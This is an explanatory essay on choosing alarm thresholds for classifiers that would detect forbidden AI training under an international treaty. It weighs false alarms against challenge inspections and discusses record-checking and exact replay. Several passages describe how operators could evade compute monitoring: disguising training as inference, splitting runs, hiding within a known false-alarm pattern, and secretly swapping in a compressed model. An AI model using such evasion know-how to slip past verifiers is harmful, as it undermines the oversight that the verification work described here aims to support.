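# Setting detection thresholds for AI compute classifiers when a false alarm can trigger a challenge inspection

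## What a compute classifier decides, and how a flag can lead to an inspection

A workload classifier is software that uses measurements such as power draw to identify what kind of job a chip or cluster of chips is running. Interest in these classifiers comes from proposals for international agreements that would limit the training of AI models. A government that signed such an agreement would want to know whether other signatories were training in secret, and AI chips give off physical traces of what they do. Every classifier makes errors, so someone has to choose how closely a job must resemble forbidden training before the software reports it. That choice matters more when a report can lead one state to demand entry to another state's data center.

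### Training and inference

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for computing with them. Using a finished model is called inference. An input, such as a question, passes through the network from the first layer to the last to produce an answer. This is the forward pass, and it doesn't change the weights. Training also begins with a forward pass, but the training program then measures how far the output was from the desired one and works back through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This is the backward pass. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, which is called the weight update. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

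Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times the energy of inference on the same amount of text. A classifier can detect that difference from outside, along with the regular cycle of forward and backward passes. The most reliable sign of training would be the weight update itself. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggest watching a chip's memory for changing weights, a method they expected to take up to three years to develop. They consider numerical precision too unreliable to separate training from inference, because some developers train large models at low precision too.

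*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would restrict the training of new AI models but let people go on using existing ones. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The reasoning is that governments have to stop a dangerous model before it exists, because afterwards they would also have to police every use of it. It is also easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check what people do with an old one.

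The second half of that argument applies to the models of August 2025. Scher and colleagues saw no obvious way that using those models could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, but they accept that a model able to automate AI research would call for controls on inference too. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that an international agency oversee both training and inference from the start.

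### From a measurement to a flag

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier follows the usual sequence. Once a second, a program reads nine counters built into Nvidia's chips, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. It divides the readings into windows of, for example, 30 seconds and summarizes each window with figures such as the average power and how regularly the signal repeats. A random forest, a set of 400 decision trees fitted to labeled examples, then uses these figures to estimate the probability that the chip is training a model. If this score is above the threshold, the software flags the window. The classifier's operator can change the threshold at any time without refitting the trees.

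A score can also measure how much a workload differs from declared work, rather than how much it resembles training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to a chip's power supply, fitted a model only to the permitted work that the operator had declared, and scored each five-second window by how much it differed from that work. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95 percent of the windows in a separate recording of declared work scored below it. Because a single odd window is weak evidence, the monitor raises an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. Like the threshold, this persistence rule trades missed cheating against false alarms.

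Two rates describe what any such setting achieves. The detection rate is the share of forbidden training that the classifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of lawful work that it flags. Take 1,000 invented jobs, of which 50 are forbidden training and 950 are lawful, and suppose that the classifier gives each job one score between 0 and 1:

| Threshold | Forbidden jobs flagged (of 50) | Detection rate | Lawful jobs flagged (of 950) | False-alarm rate | All flags |
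|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 49 | 98% | 190 | 20% | 239 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 90% | 57 | 6% | 102 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 60% | 19 | 2% | 49 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2 catches 19 more forbidden jobs and adds 171 false alarms. Lawful jobs far outnumber forbidden ones, so even the modest false-alarm rate in the middle row makes more than half of the 102 flags false.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Random guessing would produce a straight diagonal, while a good classifier's curve bends toward the corner where detection is 100 percent and false alarms are zero. The area under the curve summarizes the classifier's quality and equals the chance that a randomly chosen forbidden job scores higher than a randomly chosen lawful one.

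Better measurements or better software can raise the whole curve. Moving the threshold only picks a different point on it, and the right point depends on how bad a missed training run is compared with a false alarm, which chip measurements cannot determine.

### Two kinds of false alarm

Some false alarms come from jobs that are not training at all. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses simulated power traces to study a meter that covers a whole facility. The meter responds to a periodic schedule rather than to training itself, so other loads with a similar cycle also set it off. Better classification can reduce these false alarms because the jobs do differ from training, and a finer sensor or a wider range of examples may reveal the difference.

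Other false alarms occur when the classifier correctly detects training, but the agreement allows that training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, a common Nvidia data-center chip, would need about a week to reach the lower compute limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. At the same rate per chip, 10,000 of them would pass the lower limit after 17 minutes and the upper one after 28 hours. On that cluster, a ten-minute run needs no permission and a 30-hour run is forbidden, but any 30 seconds of activity can look exactly the same in both.

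Besides a training run's size, a window leaves out which rules apply to the run. The draft sets a lower ceiling, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. It also lets the coalition's technical body exempt safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, in some cases above the general ban. A monitor could help estimate size by adding up how long a cluster has been training, but approvals and exemptions are recorded only on paper, and no sensor can detect them in a power trace.

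Suppose 19 of the 950 lawful jobs in the table are permitted training. Software that recognized training perfectly would flag those 19 along with all 50 forbidden jobs. The false-alarm rate would be 2 percent, and further work on recognizing training would not lower it.

Rahman and Tajdari report that, before they tested it against new disguises, their classifier caught 98.9 percent of training with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent. They were testing whether a chip was training, so they counted every flagged training window as a success. Under an agreement that permits small training runs, some of those flags would be false alarms. The 3.06 percent excludes them because it covers only inference and work unrelated to AI.

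The risk of flagging permitted training by mistake depends on what the agreement allows. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes schemes that check whether chips run only permitted inference from schemes that check whether training stays within agreed restrictions. If states paused all training, there would be no permitted training to flag by mistake, but they would give up every useful small run. Lui notes that checking limits on training is arguably technically harder, but it lets some training continue.

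### From a flag to a challenge inspection

Kimpson compares a flag to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The verifier must investigate an anomaly, but the explanation may be an honest error or a necessary change of plan, so a flag is not an accusation. If flags accumulate at one site, a person will eventually treat them as a case and seek clarification, for instance by questioning the operator, requesting a log or having the job run again. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the remaining step is to inspect the site.

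A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection that a state or an international body demands because it suspects a violation. Routine inspections follow an agreed schedule and imply no suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member state the right to request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory "for the sole purpose of clarifying and resolving any questions concerning possible non-compliance". Scher and colleagues include a similar provision in their draft. Once a council initially made up of the United States and China approves a request, the inspected state has 24 hours to grant access. The draft requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities", and how credible a flag is depends on how often the classifier flags lawful jobs by mistake.

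The same flag has much smaller consequences inside a cloud company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how providers could classify their customers' jobs with data they already hold for billing, and compare the result with what customers declare. Because the provider owns the machines, it can look up the account, write to the customer and apologize if the flag was wrong.

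When the suspected party is a state, it controls the hardware and the software, so the verifier cannot check discreetly. Asking to inspect puts one government's suspicion of another on record. Letting inspectors in may expose military or commercial secrets, a conflict that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes as a "transparency-security tradeoff". But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that verifiers could presume a violation if a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. A compliant state with secrets to protect would then have to choose between revealing them and looking guilty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips must also be off if the technical body cannot verify their use with enough assurance.

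### Where things stand in December 2026

No treaty provides for challenge inspections of AI compute, but the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have agreed to talk. In September 2026 they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*); the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, in Shenzhen, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

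On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it specifies no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. The equipment is not ready either. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies that verification would need. The UN board's experts disagreed about verification hardware built into chips for use between states. Optimists expected production at scale after two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*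 (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Classifiers and similar tools might let the data centers run again.

People who expect such an agreement to come hold three main views on how to produce and use flags. Supporters of a low threshold would flag almost anything that might be forbidden training and clear the lawful jobs through inexpensive follow-up checks. Supporters of a high threshold want few flags, each strong enough to support an accusation. A third group would rely mainly on records, with operators declaring what their chips do and the verifier auditing the declarations or rerunning some of the jobs. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes a similar system for companies,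 in which outside auditors check regular reports of how the companies use their compute. The technical disagreements are about which lawful jobs look like training, how many false alarms a large fleet would produce, and how many more would follow once engineers had retrained a classifier to catch disguised training. The other disagreements are about how states behave, specifically what harm wrong accusations have done in past arms control and whether the accuser or the accused should have to explain a flagged job.

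## The case for a low threshold and the case for a high one

The right threshold depends partly on who is monitoring whom. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept extra false alarms to catch every run, and a cloud provider to prefer a higher threshold that avoids disturbing lawful customers. Both must weigh the harm of missing a forbidden run, M, against the harm of following up a lawful job, U. If a job has probability p of being forbidden training, the expected harm is pM from ignoring it and (1 − p)U from following it up. Following up is therefore worthwhile whenever p is greater than U/(U + M). A verifier who considers a missed run 99 times as harmful as an unneeded follow-up should look into any job with more than a 1 percent chance of being forbidden training. If a missed run is only three times as harmful, that figure rises to 25 percent.

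People who want a low threshold think the harm from a missed violation (M) is enormous and the harm from an unnecessary follow-up (U) is small. People who want a high threshold mostly agree about M, but they think U is large when the follow-up involves a rival state, and that every false alarm makes the next flag harder to believe.

### Flagging anything that could be training

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) makes the most detailed case for a low threshold. Seferis and Fist worry about compute structuring, in which a developer splits a large training run into pieces that are each too small to report. The pieces can run one after another or side by side, under different accounts or with different cloud providers. A developer can also disguise training, for instance by adding fake internet traffic so that it looks like serving a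 model to customers.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers run two algorithms on the records they keep about each job. The first labels the job "training", "potentially training" or "non-training" by comparing it with three limits, without computing a classifier score. The limits are C for total operations, R for operations per second, and B for the speed at which the servers exchange data.

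Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10²⁴ operations. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, 100 times as many. They leave this margin because many smaller jobs can add up to one reportable run. R should be low enough that a developer who stayed under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model, by which time the rest of the field would have advanced. Spread over three years, 10²⁶ operations come to about 10¹⁸ a second, roughly the peak output of 1,000 H100s. B should match the speed of the best connectors between chips. Seferis and Fist give no figure, so the example below assumes 50 gigabytes a second.

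Suppose a company rents 2,000 H100s for three days and has an existing model summarize a huge archive of documents. Each server holds its own copy of the model, so the servers have little to tell each other. The job is ordinary inference, and the first algorithm handles it as follows:

| Lines | What the algorithm does | The example job |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Takes in the requested hardware and the measurements from the run, sets the three limits, and defines the three labels | C = 10²⁴ operations, R = 10¹⁸ per second, B = 50 GB per second |
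| 4–5 | Looks up the customer's identity and declaration | A document company that declared inference |
| 6–8 | Returns "training" if the customer declared training | Does not apply |
| 9 | Retrieves the theoretical number of operations, the duration and the bandwidth between servers | 5.2 × 10²³ operations, three days, 2 GB per second |
| 10–11 | Returns "training" if the job reaches all three limits | It reaches only one |
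| 12–13 | Returns "potentially training" if the job reaches any one limit | 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second is above R, so the algorithm flags the job |
| 14–16 | Returns "non-training" otherwise | Does not apply |

Declaring inference did not help the company, because only a declaration of training decides the result at line 7, and declaring inference has no effect on the later lines. The "or" in line 12 makes the rule very sensitive, because a job must stay below all three limits to avoid being flagged. A chatbot running on 200 H100s would stay well below R, but it would reach C after 58 days, and the algorithm would flag it solely because of how long it had run.

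The second algorithm looks for training runs split across several jobs. It collects all of a customer's jobs that the first algorithm considered potential training, then adds up those that ran in sequence and those that ran in parallel while exchanging a lot of data. If the sum reaches the legal compute limit, or the combined speed reaches R, it labels the customer "to-be-inspected". The sum leaves out any piece that the first algorithm labeled "non-training", so an error at the first stage can hide an entire run, which is a good reason to make that stage sensitive. But taken literally, the second algorithm would also label the document company "to-be-inspected", because its single job was already twice as fast as R.

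Seferis and Fist accept such results. They prefer to "err on the side of caution" because they think some unneeded inspections are better than one missed run, especially if future AI systems pose severe risks. They also argue that disguises can only add activity. A developer can pad a training run with fake traffic or extra computation, but the run still needs the same operations, speed and data exchange. Padding therefore can't bring the run under limits that are set below what frontier training requires.

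This is an advantage over a statistical classifier, which an evader can fool by imitating inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* noted in 2025 that earlier classifiers had worked only in settings where nobody was trying to fool them, so their value for international verification was unclear. A verifier who distrusts the classifier has reason to flag more.

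Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if developers could train the parts of a model separately with almost no data exchange. They also cite estimates that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. To keep up, a regulator would have to cut C by a factor of about nine over two years, and every cut would put more lawful jobs above the limit.

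Finally, they assume that wrongly treating a job as training does little harm, because only a few cloud providers and companies can finance frontier training. Elsewhere they say that fewer than ten providers are capable of it. They call this error a false negative, but they describe a false positive.

### Inspections without an accuser

Even a correct flag achieves nothing if no government will act on it. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron. Their proposal, based on work at a research sprint held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026, is for a new international organization to monitor power grids, chip exports, cloud services and whatever telemetry operators volunteer. Anomalies in compute use would automatically trigger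 a challenge inspection, bypassing what they call the "state-accusation bottleneck".

Supporters of a low threshold favor it because U falls. If an inspection follows from a number that every member accepted in advance, it implies no hostile judgment by any government, so a false alarm need not be taken as an accusation. States also can no longer protect an ally by keeping quiet. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), who took part in the same sprint, also list the choice between automatic and requested inspections among the features that make verification tools unequal.

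Leklem and Maheshwari use a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4 percent of the time, and bilateral treaties 4.9 percent. Institutional inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties. Leklem and Maheshwari read this as support for a standing international body that monitors continuously. But in 95 percent of the bilateral cases the parties inspected each other. If the agreement that mattered most were between the United States and China alone, a neutral body with the power to start inspections would have very little precedent.

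An automatic trigger also removes the chance for someone at the verifier to look at a set of flags, ask the operator a question and drop the case. Every false alarm above the threshold then leads to an inspection, so whether a case is inspected depends entirely on a number chosen in advance. Leklem and Maheshwari leave calibrating the triggers to future work.

Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification mechanisms that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. Requiring the same approval for inspections would bring back the bottleneck. Still, an inspection can be close to a penalty when unverifiable chips must be off, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

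### The attribution problem

The main argument against acting on every anomaly comes from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. The draft is undated but cites work from June 2026. Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which the inspected state colludes with all its companies to break the rules, while the verifier's government uses the verification system to try to steal model weights, code and training data.

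A verifier cannot tell from a failed check alone what caused the failure. The cause could be a covert violation, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory, or evaluation software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and warns that the threat of detection deters less if a cheater can plausibly blame a malfunction, but that the agreement "will quickly collapse under false positives" if the verifier treats every technical bug as a deliberate violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons programs as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

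Cankaya proposes a system that would check job records instead of classifying power traces, and does not recommend a classifier threshold. But the attribution problem provides the main premise of the high-threshold view, that a flag can support an accusation only if innocent explanations for it are rare.

The same draft contains an argument, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that seems to make the verifier's task easier. They studied adversaries that want their cheating to stay secret. Such an adversary will refrain from cheating if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, is greater than the expected gain. The verifier needs to catch a cheater only once. According to an appendix to Cankaya's forum post of the same title, if 1 percent of records contain a violation, 300 random checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

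Readers of the post on the forum LessWrong objected that this works only if a flag means cheating. Cankaya's system would use AI "inspector agents" to look for forbidden uses, and one commenter expected them to raise so many false alarms that a cheating state could persuade the verifier to disregard them. The sampling example in the appendix assumes that a check always finds a violation when there is one, and it leaves out false alarms. If each check of a lawful record also had a 3 percent chance of a false alarm, the 300 checks would produce about twelve flags, three real and nine false, and the verifier would have no way to tell them apart.

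Another commenter described how a cheater could exploit this and "sit inside the noise band" while the verifier learns from false alarms to dismiss anomalies. Suppose a site produces about 20 false alarms a week, and the verifier has traced them to one lawful job that runs in regular bursts. A cheater who makes hidden training look like that job adds one or two more flags, which is well within the normal weekly variation. The inspectors have already investigated dozens of such flags and found nothing.

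*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* describes a technical version of the same problem. To reduce false alarms, the verifier could keep a list for each facility of the lawful loads and hardware quirks that set off the power meter. But an operator who knew the list could disguise a training run by adjusting its rhythm to match one of the entries.

Software can also stop detecting violations, even though it doesn't get tired. When the recordings that Kimpson used to set the threshold included lawful work the monitor had never learned, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed every episode of hidden training. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier would have had no sign of the problem. Kimpson's remedy is to show the monitor known examples of training and check that it raises an alarm. A verifier could test its staff the same way by occasionally staging a violation.

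Supporters of a low threshold can reply that a serious training run lasts for weeks, which gives the verifier many chances to detect it. Training keeps producing flags at the same site, whereas a bit flip happens once, so repeated flags help the verifier rule out random faults. They help much less with a lawful job that runs every day and also keeps producing flags, which is the kind of job an evader would imitate.

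### Crying wolf

Seferis and Fist compare compute structuring to the splitting of financial transactions, a problem banking regulators have already dealt with. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers broke large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the United States added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files whenever it considers something suspicious. The standard was deliberately vague so that launderers could not plan around it. Banks risked fines for failing to report a transaction that turned out to be laundering, but faced no penalty for reporting an honest customer.

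Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modeled how a bank behaves under these rules. The model has one transfer, which is money laundering with probability α. The bank can pay to examine the transfer, and then receives a high or low signal of suspicion that is correct with probability δ. It then decides whether to file a report. Filing costs a small amount. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. More effort gives it a better chance of discovering the truth, but the cost grows with the square of the effort. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

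A bank that has examined a transfer compares the cost of filing a report with the expected cost of not filing, which is the chance that the transfer is laundering, times the chance that the government finds out, times the fine. If the fine is very low, the bank doesn't examine transfers. If it is moderate, the bank examines them and reports only those with a high signal, which is the best outcome. If it is very high, the bank reports everything, because even a transfer with a low signal might be laundering, and the expected fine is more than the cost of filing.

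To see what the government loses in the last case, take 1,000 transfers with α at 5 percent and δ at 90 percent. Fifty transfers are laundering, and 45 of them give a high signal, as do 95 of the 950 honest ones. A bank that reports only high signals files 140 reports, of which 32 percent concern real laundering. If the bank reports all 1,000 transfers, the share is 5 percent, which the government already knew. In the model, the government's best effort is proportional to that share, so it investigates each selective report more than six times as hard. With these numbers, selective reporting leads to almost six times as many prosecutions as reporting everything.

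As fines increase, prosecutions therefore rise at first and then fall back to their level without reports. Society is then worse off than it would be without reports, because banks still bear the cost of examining and filing. In the version published in 2011, Takáts sums up the result as "more reports can mean less information". The model also implies that fines should be lower when laundering is more harmful, because greater harm leads the government to investigate harder, which already raises the chance that a bank is fined for not reporting. Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, to discourage banks from filing weak ones.

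American data from the period fit this account. Fines imposed by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the agency that collects the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Deposit-taking banks increased their filings by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing" by banks that reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious. Still, these are national trends over a few years, and much else changed in law enforcement after September 2001.

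Italian evidence is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) used detailed central bank data to estimate how on-site inspections changed what banks reported. Inspected banks filed more reports afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones, so pressure to report need not overwhelm investigators with useless reports. But in the model in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), accurate reporting can conflict with deterring launderers.

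Two of Takáts's assumptions fit a workload classifier poorly. The first is that the government cannot see how suspicious the bank was. A classifier produces a score, and a verifier who receives it can start with the most suspicious jobs. In the earlier table of 1,000 invented jobs, a threshold of 0.2 flagged 239 jobs, 49 of them forbidden, and a threshold of 0.8 flagged 49 jobs, 30 of them forbidden. A verifier with time for 49 follow-ups would find about ten forbidden jobs by picking at random from the 239 flags. By working down from the highest score, it would find the same 30 as with the high threshold and still have 190 weaker flags to return to later. Extra flags do most of their damage when someone reduces the score to a yes or no, as an automatic trigger does.

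The second assumption is that nobody can reconstruct the bank's information later. But a verifier can store a power trace and re-examine it, which makes it possible to hold people responsible for careless flags as well as missed runs.

The incentive to set a low threshold carries over much better. Whoever sets the threshold can expect blame for a missed training run, while someone else bears the burden of a false alarm. A cloud provider has some reason for restraint, because customers it bothers can leave. A government that monitors a rival loses little by disrupting the rival's data centers, and may even gain from it. Reciprocity would help, because each state would be subject to the other's flags at the same threshold.

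### Whether wrong flags stay cheap between rival states

Seferis and Fist assumed that errors would be a small burden because few companies are involved. Having few companies makes reporting easier to organize, but the number of flags depends on how many jobs those companies run. Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of workloads a day. At that volume, even a low false-alarm rate would create a great deal of work, most of it on lawful jobs.

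The consequences of each error change too. When the document company's job triggers a flag, a call to the customer may settle the matter. If a defense ministry runs the same job on intercepted communications, using its own 2,000 chips, the measurements and the flag are identical. But the ministry won't describe the documents or hand over the model, so the verifier can't tell whether it is protecting an intelligence operation or a training run. If the verifier is also trying to steal secrets, as Cankaya assumes, a low threshold gives it frequent excuses to ask for access, which harms the inspected state even if it has followed every rule.

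Seferis and Fist recognize that their scheme would need an international body, and they name coordination between the United States, the European Union and China as the main difficulty. But they don't revise their estimate of the consequences of a wrong flag for that setting. The estimate is reasonable for a provider and its customers, but hard to defend for an inspection of a rival's military data center.

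Suppose that one job in 1,000 is forbidden training and that the classifier correctly identifies 90 percent of forbidden jobs and 90 percent of lawful ones. A flagged job then has a 0.9 percent chance of being forbidden. If a wrongful inspection does a third as much harm as a missed run, the formula for U and M implies that the verifier should inspect only when that chance is above 25 percent, so a single flag is far too weak to justify an inspection. It would still justify a private question to the operator, provided that asking does less than about 0.9 percent as much harm as a missed run. One agreement could therefore use a low threshold for asking questions and require much stronger evidence for an inspection.

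Cankaya wants a similar approach. Engineers would first test the system to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The two sides would then agree on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each step, until the evidence points clearly to a technical error or to malice. Cankaya lists the design of this procedure as an open question.

The commenter who described the noise band doubts that any such procedure can overcome the detector's weaknesses, because the false-alarm rate limits what anyone can conclude from a flag. The commenter is right if each step only re-examines the same signal. A power trace that fits both the ministry's archive job and a training run will still fit both after the verifier studies it again. New evidence about what the chips computed could distinguish the two, if the ministry can provide it without revealing the documents' contents.

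## The case for checking records instead of trusting a classifier

Supporters of the third view want every operator to be able to prove what a job was without revealing its data, whether or not a classifier flagged the job. A classifier's score is a statistical guess, and they think one state should never accuse another based on a guess.

The simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* included five loads that were not training but ran on a similar rhythm, such as a server that received inference requests at regular intervals. Every decision rule classed all five as training in at least 97 percent of traces. A faster probe can detect the weight update, but a program can perform the update and then discard the result. Power draw does not show what the program saves, so it cannot show whether the run produced a new model.

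Training versus inference may also be the wrong distinction for a classifier to draw. Baker and colleagues note that generating synthetic training data is inference and may become a larger part of how developers build models, so they treat workload classification as a supplement to other evidence.

Checking records also changes what a state has to allege. A verifier who relies on a classifier must accuse a rival of training on the evidence that its workload resembled training. If the operator has instead agreed to keep certain records and rerun jobs on request, both sides can see whether it did. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, which is a less serious charge than secret training but much easier to prove.

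### Commit and replay

Cankaya's system overview describes how an operator could keep such records without handing them over. Suppose the defense ministry runs its archive job under that system:

1. A device called a network tap copies all traffic between the monitored servers and the outside. It turns each group of data packets into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the data. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
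2. The tap signs the hashes and sends them down a fiber that splits in two, so the ministry and the verifier receive the same ones. The ministry recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure the tap sent nothing else. It keeps the documents and lists which hashes belong to which job.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The ministry must bring the matching data into a sealed evaluation room inside its own data center, with the details needed to repeat the computation.
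4. The room holds at least three sets of computers from different suppliers. The ministry trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the job and tests whether the agreement permits it.
5. If all three reach the same verdict, the room releases it. When nothing is wrong, the verifier learns only which hashes passed.

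The ministry cannot make up a more favorable account afterwards, because the verifier already holds the hashes. If the ministry cannot produce data that match them, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the rerun gives a different output, the ministry may have misdescribed the job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the three sets of computers disagree, nothing is released from the room and the disagreement should be investigated.

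The design suits inference better than training. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which develops the tap, covers only the outer connections of a data center that answers customers' requests, but a training run exchanges most of its data inside the building. To record a training run, Cankaya would either draw the monitored boundary around the entire cluster or tap the much faster internal links, probably recording only random samples of their traffic.

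As with the random checks described earlier, the verifier needs to find only one false record. If a share *p* of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in *n* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, the operator of a site with 10,000 H100s might secretly train a model up to the 10²⁴ limit and record the work as inference. At the rate given earlier, the run needs about 280,000 chip-hours, which would occupy 390 chips, or 3.9 percent of the site, for 30 days. If each record covers the same amount of chip time, 3.9 percent of the records are false. The last column shows a much smaller violation for comparison.

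| Random checks | Chance of detection if 3.9% of records are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1% |
| 76 | 95% | 7% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total, so a site ten times as large needs about the same number. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates that rerunning 3,200 typical chatbot exchanges a day would take about one hundred-thousandth of the computing behind a large commercial service's daily traffic. Tens to hundreds of ordinary server processors could handle the reruns.

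The table assumes that a rerun always distinguishes false records from true ones. It also assumes that the hidden run left records in the log, because sampling cannot find a job that was never logged.

### When an honest rerun does not match

AI chips round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers slightly changes the total. That order depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the answers diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different outputs.

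Their own method tolerates such differences. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and normally pick each one partly at random. The operator and the verifier use the same random seed, so they should pick the same tokens. The verifier runs the operator's text through its own copy of the model and measures, at each token, how far the operator's choice scored below the one the verifier would have made. It averages these scores over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold fitted to honest runs. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly.

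After 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly detected when an operator had secretly swapped in a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Such a swap matters to a treaty because a compressed model needs less hardware, which frees chips for hidden training. But Karvonen and colleagues measured performance at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, 3,000 checks of honest records would produce about 30 false alarms.

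Differences between honest operators' hardware and software made cheating harder to identify. For one of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested, differences between two generations of Nvidia chips masked a small change in how randomly the model picked its tokens. The method detected that change when both sides used the same equipment. With the same model, switching to a widely used alternative inference program shifted the results from the reference about as much as compressing the model's working memory did, so an operator using that program in good faith would have looked like one that was cutting corners. Karvonen and colleagues excluded the program from their main set of honest runs.

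Approximate replay therefore needs a threshold of its own. Cankaya tried to remove the need by making replay exact, and found that most of the apparent randomness disappears if the operator records five things:

- the type of chip
- the model's exact weights
- how the operator divided the model among chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes while a model runs, and logging it takes one whole number per step. Cankaya also wrote an emulator that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of Nvidia's chips. In the most complicated part of a small open model, it exactly reproduced all 71 million intermediate values.

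With exact replay, a mismatch always means something is wrong, but the cause can be trivial. Intermediate values shifted by 1 to 5 percent between two releases of Nvidia's software, so an operator that mistakenly logged the wrong release would fail the check. Some routines for compressed models add numbers in whatever order the chip finishes them, so even identical runs give different results. Hardware faults can also change a result, but Baker and colleagues consider them very rare and would repeat the computation.

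These false alarms are easier to clear up than a flag from a power trace. Each combination of chip and software rounds numbers in its own way, so the verifier could repeat the job with the previous software release and see whether the outputs agree. If one server caused the mismatches, they will cluster in its records. Baker and colleagues suggest temporarily examining a suspicious site more intensively, for instance by sampling more of its work. Every rerun under different conditions yields new evidence, which partly solves the attribution problem.

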